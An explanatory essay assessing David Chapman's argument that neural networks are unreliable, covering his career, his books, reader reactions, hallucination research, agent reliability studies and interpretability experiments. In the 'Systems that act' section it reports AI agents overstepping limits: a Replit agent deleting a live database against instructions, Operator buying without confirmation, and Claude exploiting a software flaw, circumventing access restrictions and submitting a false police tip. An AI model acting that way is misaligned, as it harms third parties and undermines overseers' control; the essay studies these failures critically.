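# David Chapman's case for mistrusting machine learning

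## Who David Chapman is and what he argues

David Chapman is a writer and former artificial intelligence researcher. He argues that neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT and most other current AI, are unreliable, poorly understood and unsafe for most of the jobs people give them. He makes the case in *Better without AI* (2023), a short book for general readers, and in *Gradient Dissent*, a more technical companion. He wants engineers to replace neural networks with methods they understand, and in places he calls for shutting down AI altogether.

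Chapman took a degree in mathematics and then a doctorate in AI at MIT. By his own account, he later founded, ran and sold a biotech informatics company. At MIT he worked with Philip Agre, a fellow doctoral student. Most AI researchers then assumed that people and robots act by making plans and carrying them out. In 1985, as Chapman recalls in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, several researchers including himself independently came to think that activity does not need plans. He and Agre wrote a program, Pengi, to demonstrate this. It played a video game in which the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. Both the penguin and the bees can kick the blocks. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman reported that the program produced complex, apparently planned behaviour without needing an explicit model of the world. It chose each action based on the current situation.

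His doctoral thesis, *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (1990), describes a second game-playing program, Sonja, which could play alone or take advice from a human. Chapman explains in *instructed activity*, on his site Meaningness, that what an instruction meant depended on the situation, unlike a programmer's command. Told to get the amulet, Sonja might first have to cross a dungeon and fight off monsters. He also kept Sonja's computations within what neuroscience allowed for real brains, which is relevant to his later complaints about loose talk of "brain-like" machines.

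The older research programme that he and Agre attacked, now known as "good old-fashioned AI", collapsed around 1990. Chapman had shared its assumptions until 1986, and the lesson he drew from its failure has shaped everything he has written on AI since. He explains it in *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, an essay on Meaningness that predates ChatGPT by several years. In his account, the old theories were interesting and plausible, but researchers went decades without testing them hard, and when they did, they found that "nearly all of it was false". He thinks machine learning researchers are repeating the mistake. A typical paper reports the percentage of answers that a kind of network got right on a particular task. It offers no hypothesis about why, so nobody can tell whether the success will carry over to the next task.

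Chapman compares impressive AI demonstrations to an imagined 1950s television advertisement for a dishwasher. The advertisement shows a pile of dirty plates, then cuts to a stack of clean ones. A viewer who has never heard of a dishwasher might well picture a robot with two arms and conclude that it could also vacuum the floor and make the bed. Only someone who knows that the machine is a box that sprays hot water can say what else it will and won't do. Chapman believes that AI demonstrations mislead people, including researchers, in the same way. He also admits that his doubts about deep learning rest mainly on his guesses about how the systems do their tasks.

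Much of his other writing, including his book *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, is about what he calls meta-rationality, the skill of judging whether and how a formal method fits a messy situation. This applies to AI because a high benchmark score is a result on a tidy formal problem, and Chapman regularly asks whether that was the problem people needed to solve.

### How a neural network gets its rules

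A payroll program follows rules that a programmer wrote down, but nobody can write such rules for spotting a cat in a photograph. A computer stores the photograph as a grid of numbers, and nearly all the numbers that make up the cat change when it turns round. A neural network gets its behaviour from examples instead of written rules.

Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results with one further adjustable number, and passes the total through a fixed function *f*:

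output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The function *f* may simply turn negative totals into zero, but without a nonlinear function of some kind, any stack of neurons would reduce to a single weighted sum. Engineers arrange the neurons in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The name "neuron" comes from brain cells, though *From Biological to Artificial Neurons*, a textbook chapter, describes the artificial unit as "a heavily idealized caricature" of the biological one.

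The weights start out more or less random, so the network's first answers are useless. Training improves them by adjusting the weights. Suppose a neuron only multiplies its input by a weight *w*, that *w* is 0.5, and that the right answer for an input of 2 is 3. The neuron gives 1, so the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to *w* as 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, which means that raising *w* slightly will lower the error. The training program subtracts a small fraction of the slope from *w*. If that fraction is a tenth, *w* becomes 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. The neuron now gives 2.6, and the error has dropped from 4 to 0.16.

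A real network has millions or billions of weights, most of them several layers away from the output. Backpropagation, or "backprop", finds the slope for each weight. It starts from the error at the output and works back one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. Together, the slopes form the gradient. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, and Chapman's title is a pun on the term. For a language model, which Chapman prefers to call a "text generator", the examples are stretches of text and the right answer is whatever came next.

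Engineers know exactly how they trained a network and can print out every weight, but they still don't know what steps the finished network goes through when it recognises a cat. Chapman calls this missing knowledge run-time algorithmic understanding, and most of his complaints stem from its absence.

Like Chapman, Geoffrey Hinton has wished backprop away, though he did as much as anyone to establish it. The blog post *What Neural Nets Really Are* quotes a news story in which he told a reporter "throw it all away and start again". But his worry was different from Chapman's. He suspected that backprop would never produce networks that learn without labelled examples, and language models have since used it to learn from enormous amounts of unlabelled text. His remark therefore gives Chapman less support than it first appears to.

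### The two texts and the charges

Chapman put *Better without AI* on the web, where it is still free, before the 216-page paperback came out in December 2023. He begins with the superintelligent machines of science fiction and argues that power, more than intelligence, would make them dangerous. He then discusses harms from systems already in use, proposes seven practical actions, questions whether scientific progress needs AI, and ends by asking what sort of future people would like.

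The seven actions are to end digital surveillance, to build and require real computer security, to mistrust machine learning, to fight unsafe AI with science and engineering, to resist ideologies that algorithms spread, to recognise that AI is probably doing more harm than good, and to give it a bad public image. Most of these have little to do with how neural networks work. For example, cutting off the supply of personal data would make sense against any technology that relies on it. "Mistrust machine learning" is the action that depends on a technical claim, and Chapman wrote *Gradient Dissent* to support that claim.

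In the chapter summaries that accompany the audiobook on Play Podcasts' *Fluidity*, Chapman writes that neural networks are expensive, need huge amounts of data and have built-in limits on what they can do. He also calls them "deceptive", "poorly understood" and "unfixably unreliable". Expense and the need for data are drawbacks that a buyer may decide to accept. The claim about limited capability is a forecast that can be checked against each new model. His case rests mainly on "poorly understood" and "unfixably unreliable", and especially on the word "unfixably". Chapman holds that the defect lies in the method itself, so that more training or more data will not remove it, whereas engineers have made many other technologies more reliable over time. Whether the record of systems in use supports him is a separate question from whether he has described the problem well.

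"Deceptive" can reasonably be taken to mean that a network's right answers may mislead people into trusting it, though the word has annoyed some readers because arithmetic has no intentions. Chapman suspected as early as 2016 that image classifiers "cheat" by relying on colour and texture, so a network may get the right answer for a reason that will fail elsewhere.

Based on these charges, he recommends that people deprecate, avoid, regulate and replace neural networks. "Deprecate" is programmers' jargon for marking a tool as something people should stop using, even though it still runs. In a following chapter of *Gradient Dissent*, he attacks what he calls backpropaganda, misleading ways of talking about these systems, especially comparing them to brains. He thinks such talk excuses researchers from finding out how their systems work. In later chapters he calls for AI to be practiced as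 proper science and engineering, uses image classifiers to argue that researchers can understand how such systems work, and sketches a different way to build text generators.

Chapman's argument contains two claims, one stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that neural networks should be used only under controlled conditions, where somebody has checked what they do and a mistake cannot do much damage. He suggests this when he complains that people use them "without adequate safeguards", and when he says that narrow systems, built for particular technical tasks, are probably feasible, useful and safe. To establish it, he needs to show that the networks' errors are serious and hard to predict.

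Chapman makes his bolder claim in the book's introduction, where he writes that "we should shut AI down" unless someone finds a specific path to a good outcome and reason to trust it. In a later chapter he says the same of existing systems and mocks the hope of making them safe. A reader can accept the modest claim in full and still reject this one, because it requires much more than unreliability. The harms of AI as a whole must outweigh the benefits, and the burden of proof must fall on those who want to continue. Chapman's main support for placing the burden there is that people worried about AI have, he writes, produced a few dozen reasonably detailed and plausible stories that end badly and none that end well. This count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those people were looking for ways things could go wrong. Nobody in 1900 had a detailed and trustworthy scenario for how electricity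 would turn out well, either.

### Moderate apocalypses

Chapman warns of "moderate apocalypses", large disasters up to the scale of history's worst wars and oppressions. In his introduction, he places them between the concerns of two existing fields. AI ethics, as he describes it, deals with states and companies that use current technology to sort people unfairly, often along old lines of discrimination. AI safety deals with hypothetical future systems that might kill everyone. It is easy, but in his view wrong, to dismiss the first set of worries as minor and the second as improbable. He wants more attention for the wide middle ground, where the dangers are larger than those of AI ethics and more likely than those of AI safety.

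His leading example is the recommender system, the software that picks what each user of a social network or video site sees next. It is designed to hold attention, so it spreads material that makes people angry or afraid, which holds attention well. Chapman believes this process produces new and extreme ideologies that nobody designed. In one of his scenarios, it leads to a world war. In the milder ones, institutions can no longer make sense of events, with governments taking drastic steps that their own leaders cannot explain, companies following strategies nobody in them understands, and once-respected sources publishing persuasive nonsense. He thinks the decay of critical institutions is already well under way.

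The book's two halves fit together awkwardly here. In the technical half, Chapman argues that neural networks are dangerous because they fail. But a recommender that sets a country against itself is doing what its owners built it to do, and a more reliable one might do it faster. Ignorance connects the two halves, because nobody can predict what a system will do to a society without knowing how it picks what to show. But a fully understood recommender with the same aim could do the same harm, and replacing backprop would not prevent it. Chapman's proposals on surveillance and advertising money address that danger more directly than his proposals about neural networks do.

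### How readers received the book

The responses are comments rather than expert reviews, mostly from readers on public forums, many of whom use pseudonyms. The most useful are on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people concerned with AI safety write, because the commenters there know the positions Chapman is criticising.

One of them liked Chapman's practical proposals best, and thought that regulating data collection and treating AI-generated content as a consumer hazard, like a carcinogen in a product, was an overlooked strategy. Consumer protection has succeeded a number of times, and people can work on it without the skills needed for alignment theory, the attempt to work out how to make an advanced AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The same reader thought Chapman too quick to dismiss that theory as abstract and unconcerned with plausibility, and suspected that the dismissal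 served to win over a sceptical public. The criticism is fair, because Chapman grants that the extreme scenarios are possible in principle and says that no one has any idea how to prevent them, which is as good a reason for doing the theory as for dropping it.

Another commenter flatly rejected Chapman's claim that there are no good scenarios. This reader pointed to the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe, and to the idea that different minds learning about the same world may settle on similar concepts, which would make it easier to convey human values to a machine. The second point is a conjecture, but it outlines a path to a good outcome, which Chapman says is missing. He could fairly reply that it doesn't give anyone much confidence in taking that path. A third commenter doubted that middling disasters are more likely than very good or very bad outcomes, and Chapman's introduction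 offers no estimate that would settle the question.

Readers on the community site MetaFilter were harsher. In *Moderate apocalypses* (2025), a discussion that chavenet opened there, one user took the book for a polemic by someone angry that neural networks had beaten "whatever late 80s tech he worked with". The jibe is partly fair, since Chapman thinks that his and Agre's line of research perhaps deserved to go further, but he is just as hard on the symbolic AI in which he trained. Another user objected that the recommender scenarios rest on too online a view of human behaviour and allow too little for how well people adapt. This is a better objection because evidence could settle it.

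On the book's Goodreads page, Timon Ruban welcomed Chapman's interest in research on how networks work internally. He also wrote in April 2024, less than four months after the paperback appeared, that many of the claims already seemed out of date.

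## Whether neural networks are too unreliable to use

Chapman argues that neural networks are unreliable in two chapters, "Mistrust machine learning" in the book and "Artificial neurons considered harmful" in *Gradient Dissent*. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

1. Neural networks make serious mistakes, and nobody can predict when.
2. The mistakes come from the technology itself, so correcting them one by one will not get rid of them.
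3. Therefore neural networks are unsafe for most uses, and people should avoid and replace them.

Few people who work with these systems would deny that they make unpredictable mistakes, so the argument depends mostly on the word "unfixably". If developers could fix the fault, it would make sense to wait for a better version. In his chapter summaries at Play Podcasts, Chapman writes that current AI practice is not engineering, because it lacks a basis in scientific understanding. An engineer who knows why a bridge stands up can work out what load would bring it down, but nobody can work out in the same way what would make a large network fail.

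Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires the assumption that a system with an unreliable part must itself be unreliable. Engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Computer networks, for example, constantly lose and corrupt data, but users rarely notice because software checks what arrives and requests anything missing or damaged again.

### When unreliable parts make a reliable system

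Suppose a program has to carry out 100 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the whole job. If the steps are independent, its chance of finishing the job correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To finish 99% of jobs correctly, it would need to get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

Suppose a much worse program answers a question correctly only 30% of the time. If it gets ten independent tries and a checker that never errs reviews the answers, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The program and checker together therefore produce a correct answer about 97% of the time.

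The same method works for the 100-step job. With a perfect check after every step and one retry allowed, a step fails only if both attempts go wrong, which happens one time in 10,000. The whole job then succeeds about 99% of the time, although the program is no better than before.

This depends on the tries being independent, and often they aren't. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Every answer was two or three. The right answer is one, so even a perfect checker would have rejected them all.

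The checker's mistakes matter too, especially on hard questions. Suppose it passes every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. If the program is right 30% of the time, about 90% of the answers that pass are correct. If the program is right 1% of the time, only about 17% are, because the wrong answers that pass outnumber the right ones.

Whether a neural network is too unreliable to use depends on whether someone can check its answer easily and accurately before acting on it. A proposed timetable is easy to check for clashes. Computer code is harder, since a programmer can run tests on it but the tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. A biography of an obscure person is harder still, because checking it may take as long as writing it. When a court detains someone with a high risk score, the prediction can't be checked, because nobody finds out what that person would have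 done if released.

### Proofs, and the claim of limited capability

Mathematics comes closest to having a checker that never errs. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, along with versions for Lean. The problem had been open since the late 1970s.

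It concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, even for large grids. The proofs establish that calculating the permanent with additions and multiplications takes a number of operations that grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

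People can accept this result without trusting a neural network. Someone has to read the formal statement to make sure that it expresses VP ≠ VNP and not something easier, but that is much less work than checking the proof. It doesn't matter how many failed attempts the networks may have produced first. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that an unreliable part makes a system unreliable. It doesn't contradict Chapman's description of the networks themselves, and he could add that the trust rests on Lean, a conventional program whose workings people understand.

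The proofs count more strongly against his charge that neural networks are "inherently limited in capabilities". Every technology has limits, so the charge matters only if the limits of neural networks are low enough to hinder their use. Anyone who took it to mean that such systems could never do important original research was wrong.

The charge that neural networks are "inherently" unreliable also fits badly with Chapman's worry that multi-step reasoning by text generators might become superhuman. He could be unsure which is right, but someone unsure wouldn't say "inherently", and the results of 2026 support the worry. Dropping the charge would weaken his case little, because his safety warnings are more pressing if the systems are powerful. An unreliable system that can't do much is mostly a nuisance.

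### False statements

No tool like Lean can check the answers to most questions people ask a chatbot. When the network doesn't have the answer, it often produces a plausible false one, which researchers call a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Those tests date from May 2025, but the paper's main contribution is a mathematical explanation of hallucinations that doesn't depend on any particular model.

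In its first stage of training, a language model learns the patterns in a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with the seemingly easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. They prove that, under conditions that usually hold after this stage, the model produces false statements at least about twice as often as it would sort statements wrongly. The model can't reliably sort some facts, such as people's birthdays, because there is no pattern to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

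The mathematics applies to any method that fits a model to the distribution of language, whether or not the method uses backpropagation or neural networks. A replacement for neural networks that did the same job would have the same trouble, so the result doesn't prove Chapman's claim that the fault lies in the technology, though it appears to.

"Unfixably" is too strong a word for hallucination, since a program that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, blame the persistence of hallucinations largely on how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly therefore gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose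 0.6 points on average, so admitting ignorance would score better. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing such admissions. This remedy would reduce false statements, but models would answer fewer questions, and its success would depend on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### Systems that act

An AI agent, a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a company database, can do harm directly, without anyone relying on a false statement it makes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list several failures in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses advice that would have led them to break the law.

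The researchers also measured whether agents are becoming more dependable as they become more capable. This tested something close to Chapman's premise, though the researchers don't mention him. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, 165 general tasks, such as web research, and 26 customer-service tasks involving refunds and bookings. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were.

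Accuracy rose substantially over those two years. Overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded.

This is good evidence for Chapman, though the way the researchers score consistency affects how to read it. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the score is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does an agent that always fails. If the failing agent improves until it succeeds four times out of five, its score drops to 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues chose this score to separate reliability from accuracy. Agents can therefore become much more useful without becoming more predictable, and small gains in reliability don't imply that agents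 fail as often as they used to. Some parts of reliability did improve noticeably. Newer models' stated confidence matched their results better, and they broke the rules of the customer-service task less often. The study is good evidence that neural networks are unreliable, but very little evidence that this can't be fixed.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reports a different sort of failure. Claude, the company's model, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the cases involved US government sites. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) describes one incident, in which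 Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effect in the real world and were much less severe than security incidents it had reported in July and September.

Chapman's word "unreliable" covers these cases, but not all of them resemble the program that slips on one step in a hundred. Claude used URL shorteners to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool, which was competent but not what its makers wanted. Greater capability should reduce slips, but it could make such workarounds more frequent. Retrying also can't undo sending a form to the police, so the check has to come before the form goes out.

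### Predictions about people

For evidence from a different field, *Artificial Neurons Considered Harmful, Part 2* (Arnold and Chapman, 2024), the audio version of the chapter, refers listeners to Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's essay "The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools". Kapoor and Narayanan, who also worked on the study of agents, have long criticised software that supposedly predicts how individuals' lives will turn out. They regard text and image generators as immature and unreliable, but they think predictive tools will probably never work.

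The psychologist Michael Inzlicht takes nearly the opposite view, though he doesn't mention Chapman. In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, he argues that hospitals and parole boards have to make predictions anyway, and that without tools they rely on gut feeling. He thinks a flawed tool can still produce better and more consistent decisions than people make alone. Chapman's argument needs this comparison too, because an error rate that sounds alarming may be lower than that of the person who would otherwise decide. Inzlicht's point doesn't justify using any particular tool until someone has measured it against the people it would replace.

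Failures of prediction are weak evidence against neural networks in particular. Many risk scores come from much simpler statistical methods, and some facts about a person's future may be impossible to predict with any method, even one its makers understand well.

### Using systems that nobody fully understands

People who build and deploy these systems mostly accept that they don't fully understand them, but argue that they can control them anyway. In a Fortune (2026) report on incidents in which Claude had hacked companies during testing, Anthropic explained that it tests models before release because it doesn't yet know what they can do. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, told the magazine that the job is increasingly to decide what authority an agent has and which of its actions need approval. Rabanser and colleagues recommend human oversight, monitoring and trials in closed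 environments, with stricter requirements for agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable without that review.

The New Lines Institute (2026), a policy think tank, is closer to Chapman here. In a March report, it called machine learning a success story but complex models unreliable, because they come with no guarantees of performance. People need such guarantees for a reactor or an aircraft, though not for most office work.

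Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, thinks companies can use AI models while mistrusting them. He says they should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task (*Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, The Next Web, October 2026). Microsoft has a commercial interest in companies continuing to use AI, but the comparison is reasonable. Employers don't know how their employees' brains work, and they manage with references, limited permissions and audits. The comparison fails when many copies of one model are in use, because they all share the same flaws, while human employees rarely make the same strange mistake at the same time.

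The incidents at Anthropic show both the use of such controls and a gap in them. Testing is supposed to catch dangerous behaviour before it reaches the public, but here the tests themselves touched other people's systems. The company responded by restricting permissions, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. That fix required no knowledge of what goes on inside Claude, but it came after the false tip had gone to the police.

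Even better procedures can't remove a basic limit of testing. If a system passes *N* independent trials without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*N*. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 clean trials, which is practical for software. But Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years for a single machine, and the trials would have to resemble real use throughout. Because aviation engineers can't do this either, they rely on knowing how the parts work, how each can fail and what the backups will do. Chapman says this kind of knowledge is missing for neural networks. Permissions and monitoring are a poor substitute for it where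 one failure could kill hundreds of people.

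## What experiments inside neural networks have shown

Chapman thinks AI researchers could gain the kind of knowledge aviation engineers rely on, but have mostly neglected to look for it. He made this complaint in his Meaningness essay on progress in AI and again in *Gradient Dissent*, arguing that current practice is neither science nor engineering.

Chapman defines engineering as applying well-understood methods to a well-defined problem to get a solution with known properties. A company whose neural network raises its advertising click rate by 0.73% has a useful result, but if nobody knows why the rate rose, it might fall again tomorrow. Science means finding out where an improvement came from. Researchers would have to run many variants of a program on many variants of the task, and then try quite different programs, until only one explanation survived. Chapman finds the neglect of such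 work especially odd in AI, where researchers can repeat an experiment exactly, as few other fields can. He compares their habits to those of social psychologists before many findings in that field failed to replicate, and expects many AI results to prove false for the same reasons, such as missing controls and unreported failures.

The comparison with psychology is only partly fair. When a psychological finding fails to replicate, little of it remains, but a working translation program still translates even if its makers were wrong about why it works. They may also be wrong to expect the method to work elsewhere.

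His later complaint is narrower. In the notes to *Do AI As Science Instead*, Arnold and Chapman (2024) call the best research on machine learning "scientifically excellent", but object that it treats the network as a black box and studies what happens during training. Researchers can predict fairly well, for example, how a language model's average error will fall as they add data and computing power, but a hospital can't use that prediction to identify which question the model will get wrong.

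The essay also contains an early version of Chapman's complaint about backpropaganda, in the form of an imaginary conversation. A researcher says that neural networks are promising because they work like brains. When asked why nobody can explain them, the researcher answers that nobody can explain brains either. The questioner mentions people who have analysed particular networks and found something boring inside, and the researcher replies that a neural network can in principle perform any computation, as brains can. "So can my phone", says the questioner. Chapman admits that he may be exaggerating for comic effect, but his factual point is sound. Artificial neurons derive from a 1943 model that was reasonable biology at the time. Since then, AI researchers have changed the model mainly to make it compute better, while neuroscientists have adopted a much more complicated picture of real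 neurons. The comparison with brains is a poor excuse for not looking inside a network, but only experiments can show whether people who look will find something they can understand.

### The algorithm in the middle

In *Do AI As Science And Engineering Instead*, Arnold and Chapman (2024) say that understanding the algorithms a network uses at run time is the kind of understanding that matters most for safety. Alon Zakai, who has worked in neuroscience and computer science and blogs as kripken (2026), explains what is missing using the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme, which describes a system by its goal, its algorithm for reaching that goal, and its physical implementation. A conventional chess program's goal is to win, and its implementation is computer code running on a chip. Someone who wants to beat the program needs to know its algorithm. A trap that takes four moves to close will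 catch a program that looks only three moves ahead, and any unusual opening will beat one that has only memorised positions.

The people who train a neural network choose the goal and the arithmetic, but not the algorithm it learns. In a few cases, researchers have worked out that algorithm afterwards. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), which Chapman lists among his sources, Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small network to give the remainder when the sum of two numbers between 0 and 112 is divided by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7. At first the network only memorised its training examples. Much later in training, it began to answer correctly for pairs it had never seen.

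The researchers found that it had come to treat each number as an angle, like a position on a clock face with 113 hours. For a whole number *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), does the same with *b*, and combines them by a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

With the matching rule for sines, the network then gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). For the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1, its highest value. For any one value of *k*, some wrong answers score almost as well, but which ones do so differs from one value to the next. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of *k*, and only the right answer gets the highest score on all five.

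Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network, which failed without the five they had identified but did no worse without the others. This is the sort of hypothesis and test that Chapman says AI lacks. The case was very favourable, because the network was tiny and the task had a neat mathematical structure that the researchers could recognise. Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks of slightly different design learned the same task by a different procedure. Somebody therefore has to examine each network to work out its algorithm, because knowing the task and the training examples is not enough.

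### Image classifiers and texture

Chapman's main example is the image classifier, a network that names the object in a picture. In his chapter summary at Fluidity, he claims that researchers can understand such networks at the level of the algorithm, and that these networks, at least, get their power from checking for a vast number of "simple, shallow patterns" in parallel. On this account, a classifier that labels a photograph "cat" has found many small patches that tend to occur in cat photographs, and may have no representation of a whole cat.

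The best-known evidence comes from Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, are the type of network that then dominated image recognition. The researchers used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks sorted these images into 16 categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% matched the shape for people, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a standard network.

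Geirhos told The Register (2019) that the training photographs may be too easy. A person would hardly think of recognising a car by its tyre pattern, he said, but this might be the easiest solution for a network, because a car's outline is large and changes with the viewpoint. Training rewards any feature that produces the right label, so a network need not learn the car's shape if the tyres are enough.

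Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a classifier could do using only small pieces of an image. Their classifier scores how strongly each square patch, 33 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide, suggests each category. It then averages the scores, ignoring where the patches were, so it can't tell a face from the same face with its features rearranged. It still did nearly as well as ResNet-50, which could in principle use the whole image. The right label was among its top five guesses, out of 1,000 categories, for 87.6% of the ImageNet test images, compared with about 93% for ResNet-50.

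This makes Chapman's account plausible but doesn't prove it. The patch classifier shows that small patterns are enough to do well on ImageNet, but an ordinary network might get the same score in a different way.

Geirhos and colleagues also found a way to reduce the reliance on texture. When they trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in random styles, so that texture no longer indicated the category, its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. This result supports Chapman's programme, because the researchers found out what a network was relying on and used that knowledge to change it. But they did so with the same architecture and backpropagation, changing only the pictures, which counts against his word "unfixably". Dehghani and colleagues (2023) later reported a share of 87% for a vision model with 22 billion weights, the highest measured at that time, although they hadn't set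 out to reduce texture bias. Chapman's source list includes that paper. Reliance on texture evidently varies a great deal with the network and its training, so it can't be a fixed property of everything that backpropagation produces.

A more basic challenge is that the original test may have measured the wrong thing. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the repainted images carried colours and bits of outline along with the texture. The texture also covered the background, so there was more of it to detect. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. A network forced to choose between conflicting clues may also pick the more conspicuous one, even if it could recognise the object in an ordinary photograph without it.

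Burgert and colleagues therefore removed information instead of setting it in conflict. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and showed them to 20 people for a fifth of a second each. To weaken texture, they smoothed the surfaces while keeping the edges. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares. They did the same with a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt the shapes of parts. They measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept.

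| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | – | – | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer network | – | – | 65% |
| People | – | – | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, the form of parts such as an ear or a wheel, and that better training reduces this reliance. Their comparison with texture is less clear-cut than it looks from the numbers, because the smoothing was much gentler than the shuffling. In their measurements, a similar smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. They also chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, so the results come mainly from easy cases.

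The experiment casts more doubt on the word "texture" than on Chapman's broader idea. A network that keeps 83% of its accuracy when someone cuts the picture into nine squares and shuffles them doesn't depend much on the outline of the whole object. Detecting an ear is more sophisticated than detecting a patch of fur, but an ear is still a local pattern. It is hard to say whether that counts as "shallow" without a definition. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images more on texture. A hospital would have to investigate its own classifier before relying on any general account of how image classifiers work.

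### Editing and tracing language models

Text generators are harder to study, because nobody has a short list of clues, such as shape and colour, that a model might use to continue a sentence. Chapman cites *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, in which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a language model stores a fact. They gave the model a sentence about the Space Needle and scrambled the signals for its name, so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored the original signals in one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The signals that mattered most were in the middle layers, at the last word of the name. They could change weights in those layers to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even in some sentences worded quite differently from the edit.

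Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the tracing results were almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit. Editing often worked well in layers where tracing had not located the fact. The earlier researchers seemed to have found the fact and rewritten it, but a successful edit is weak evidence that the people who made it understood the network.

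Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's computations from its weights and internal signals. It has since moved from studying single facts to studying chains of steps. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers described their method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a simplified stand-in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, made of components that are mostly inactive and that people can often label, such as one for Texas. They traced how the components influenced one another and checked the results by altering signals in the real model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated components for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas signals with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

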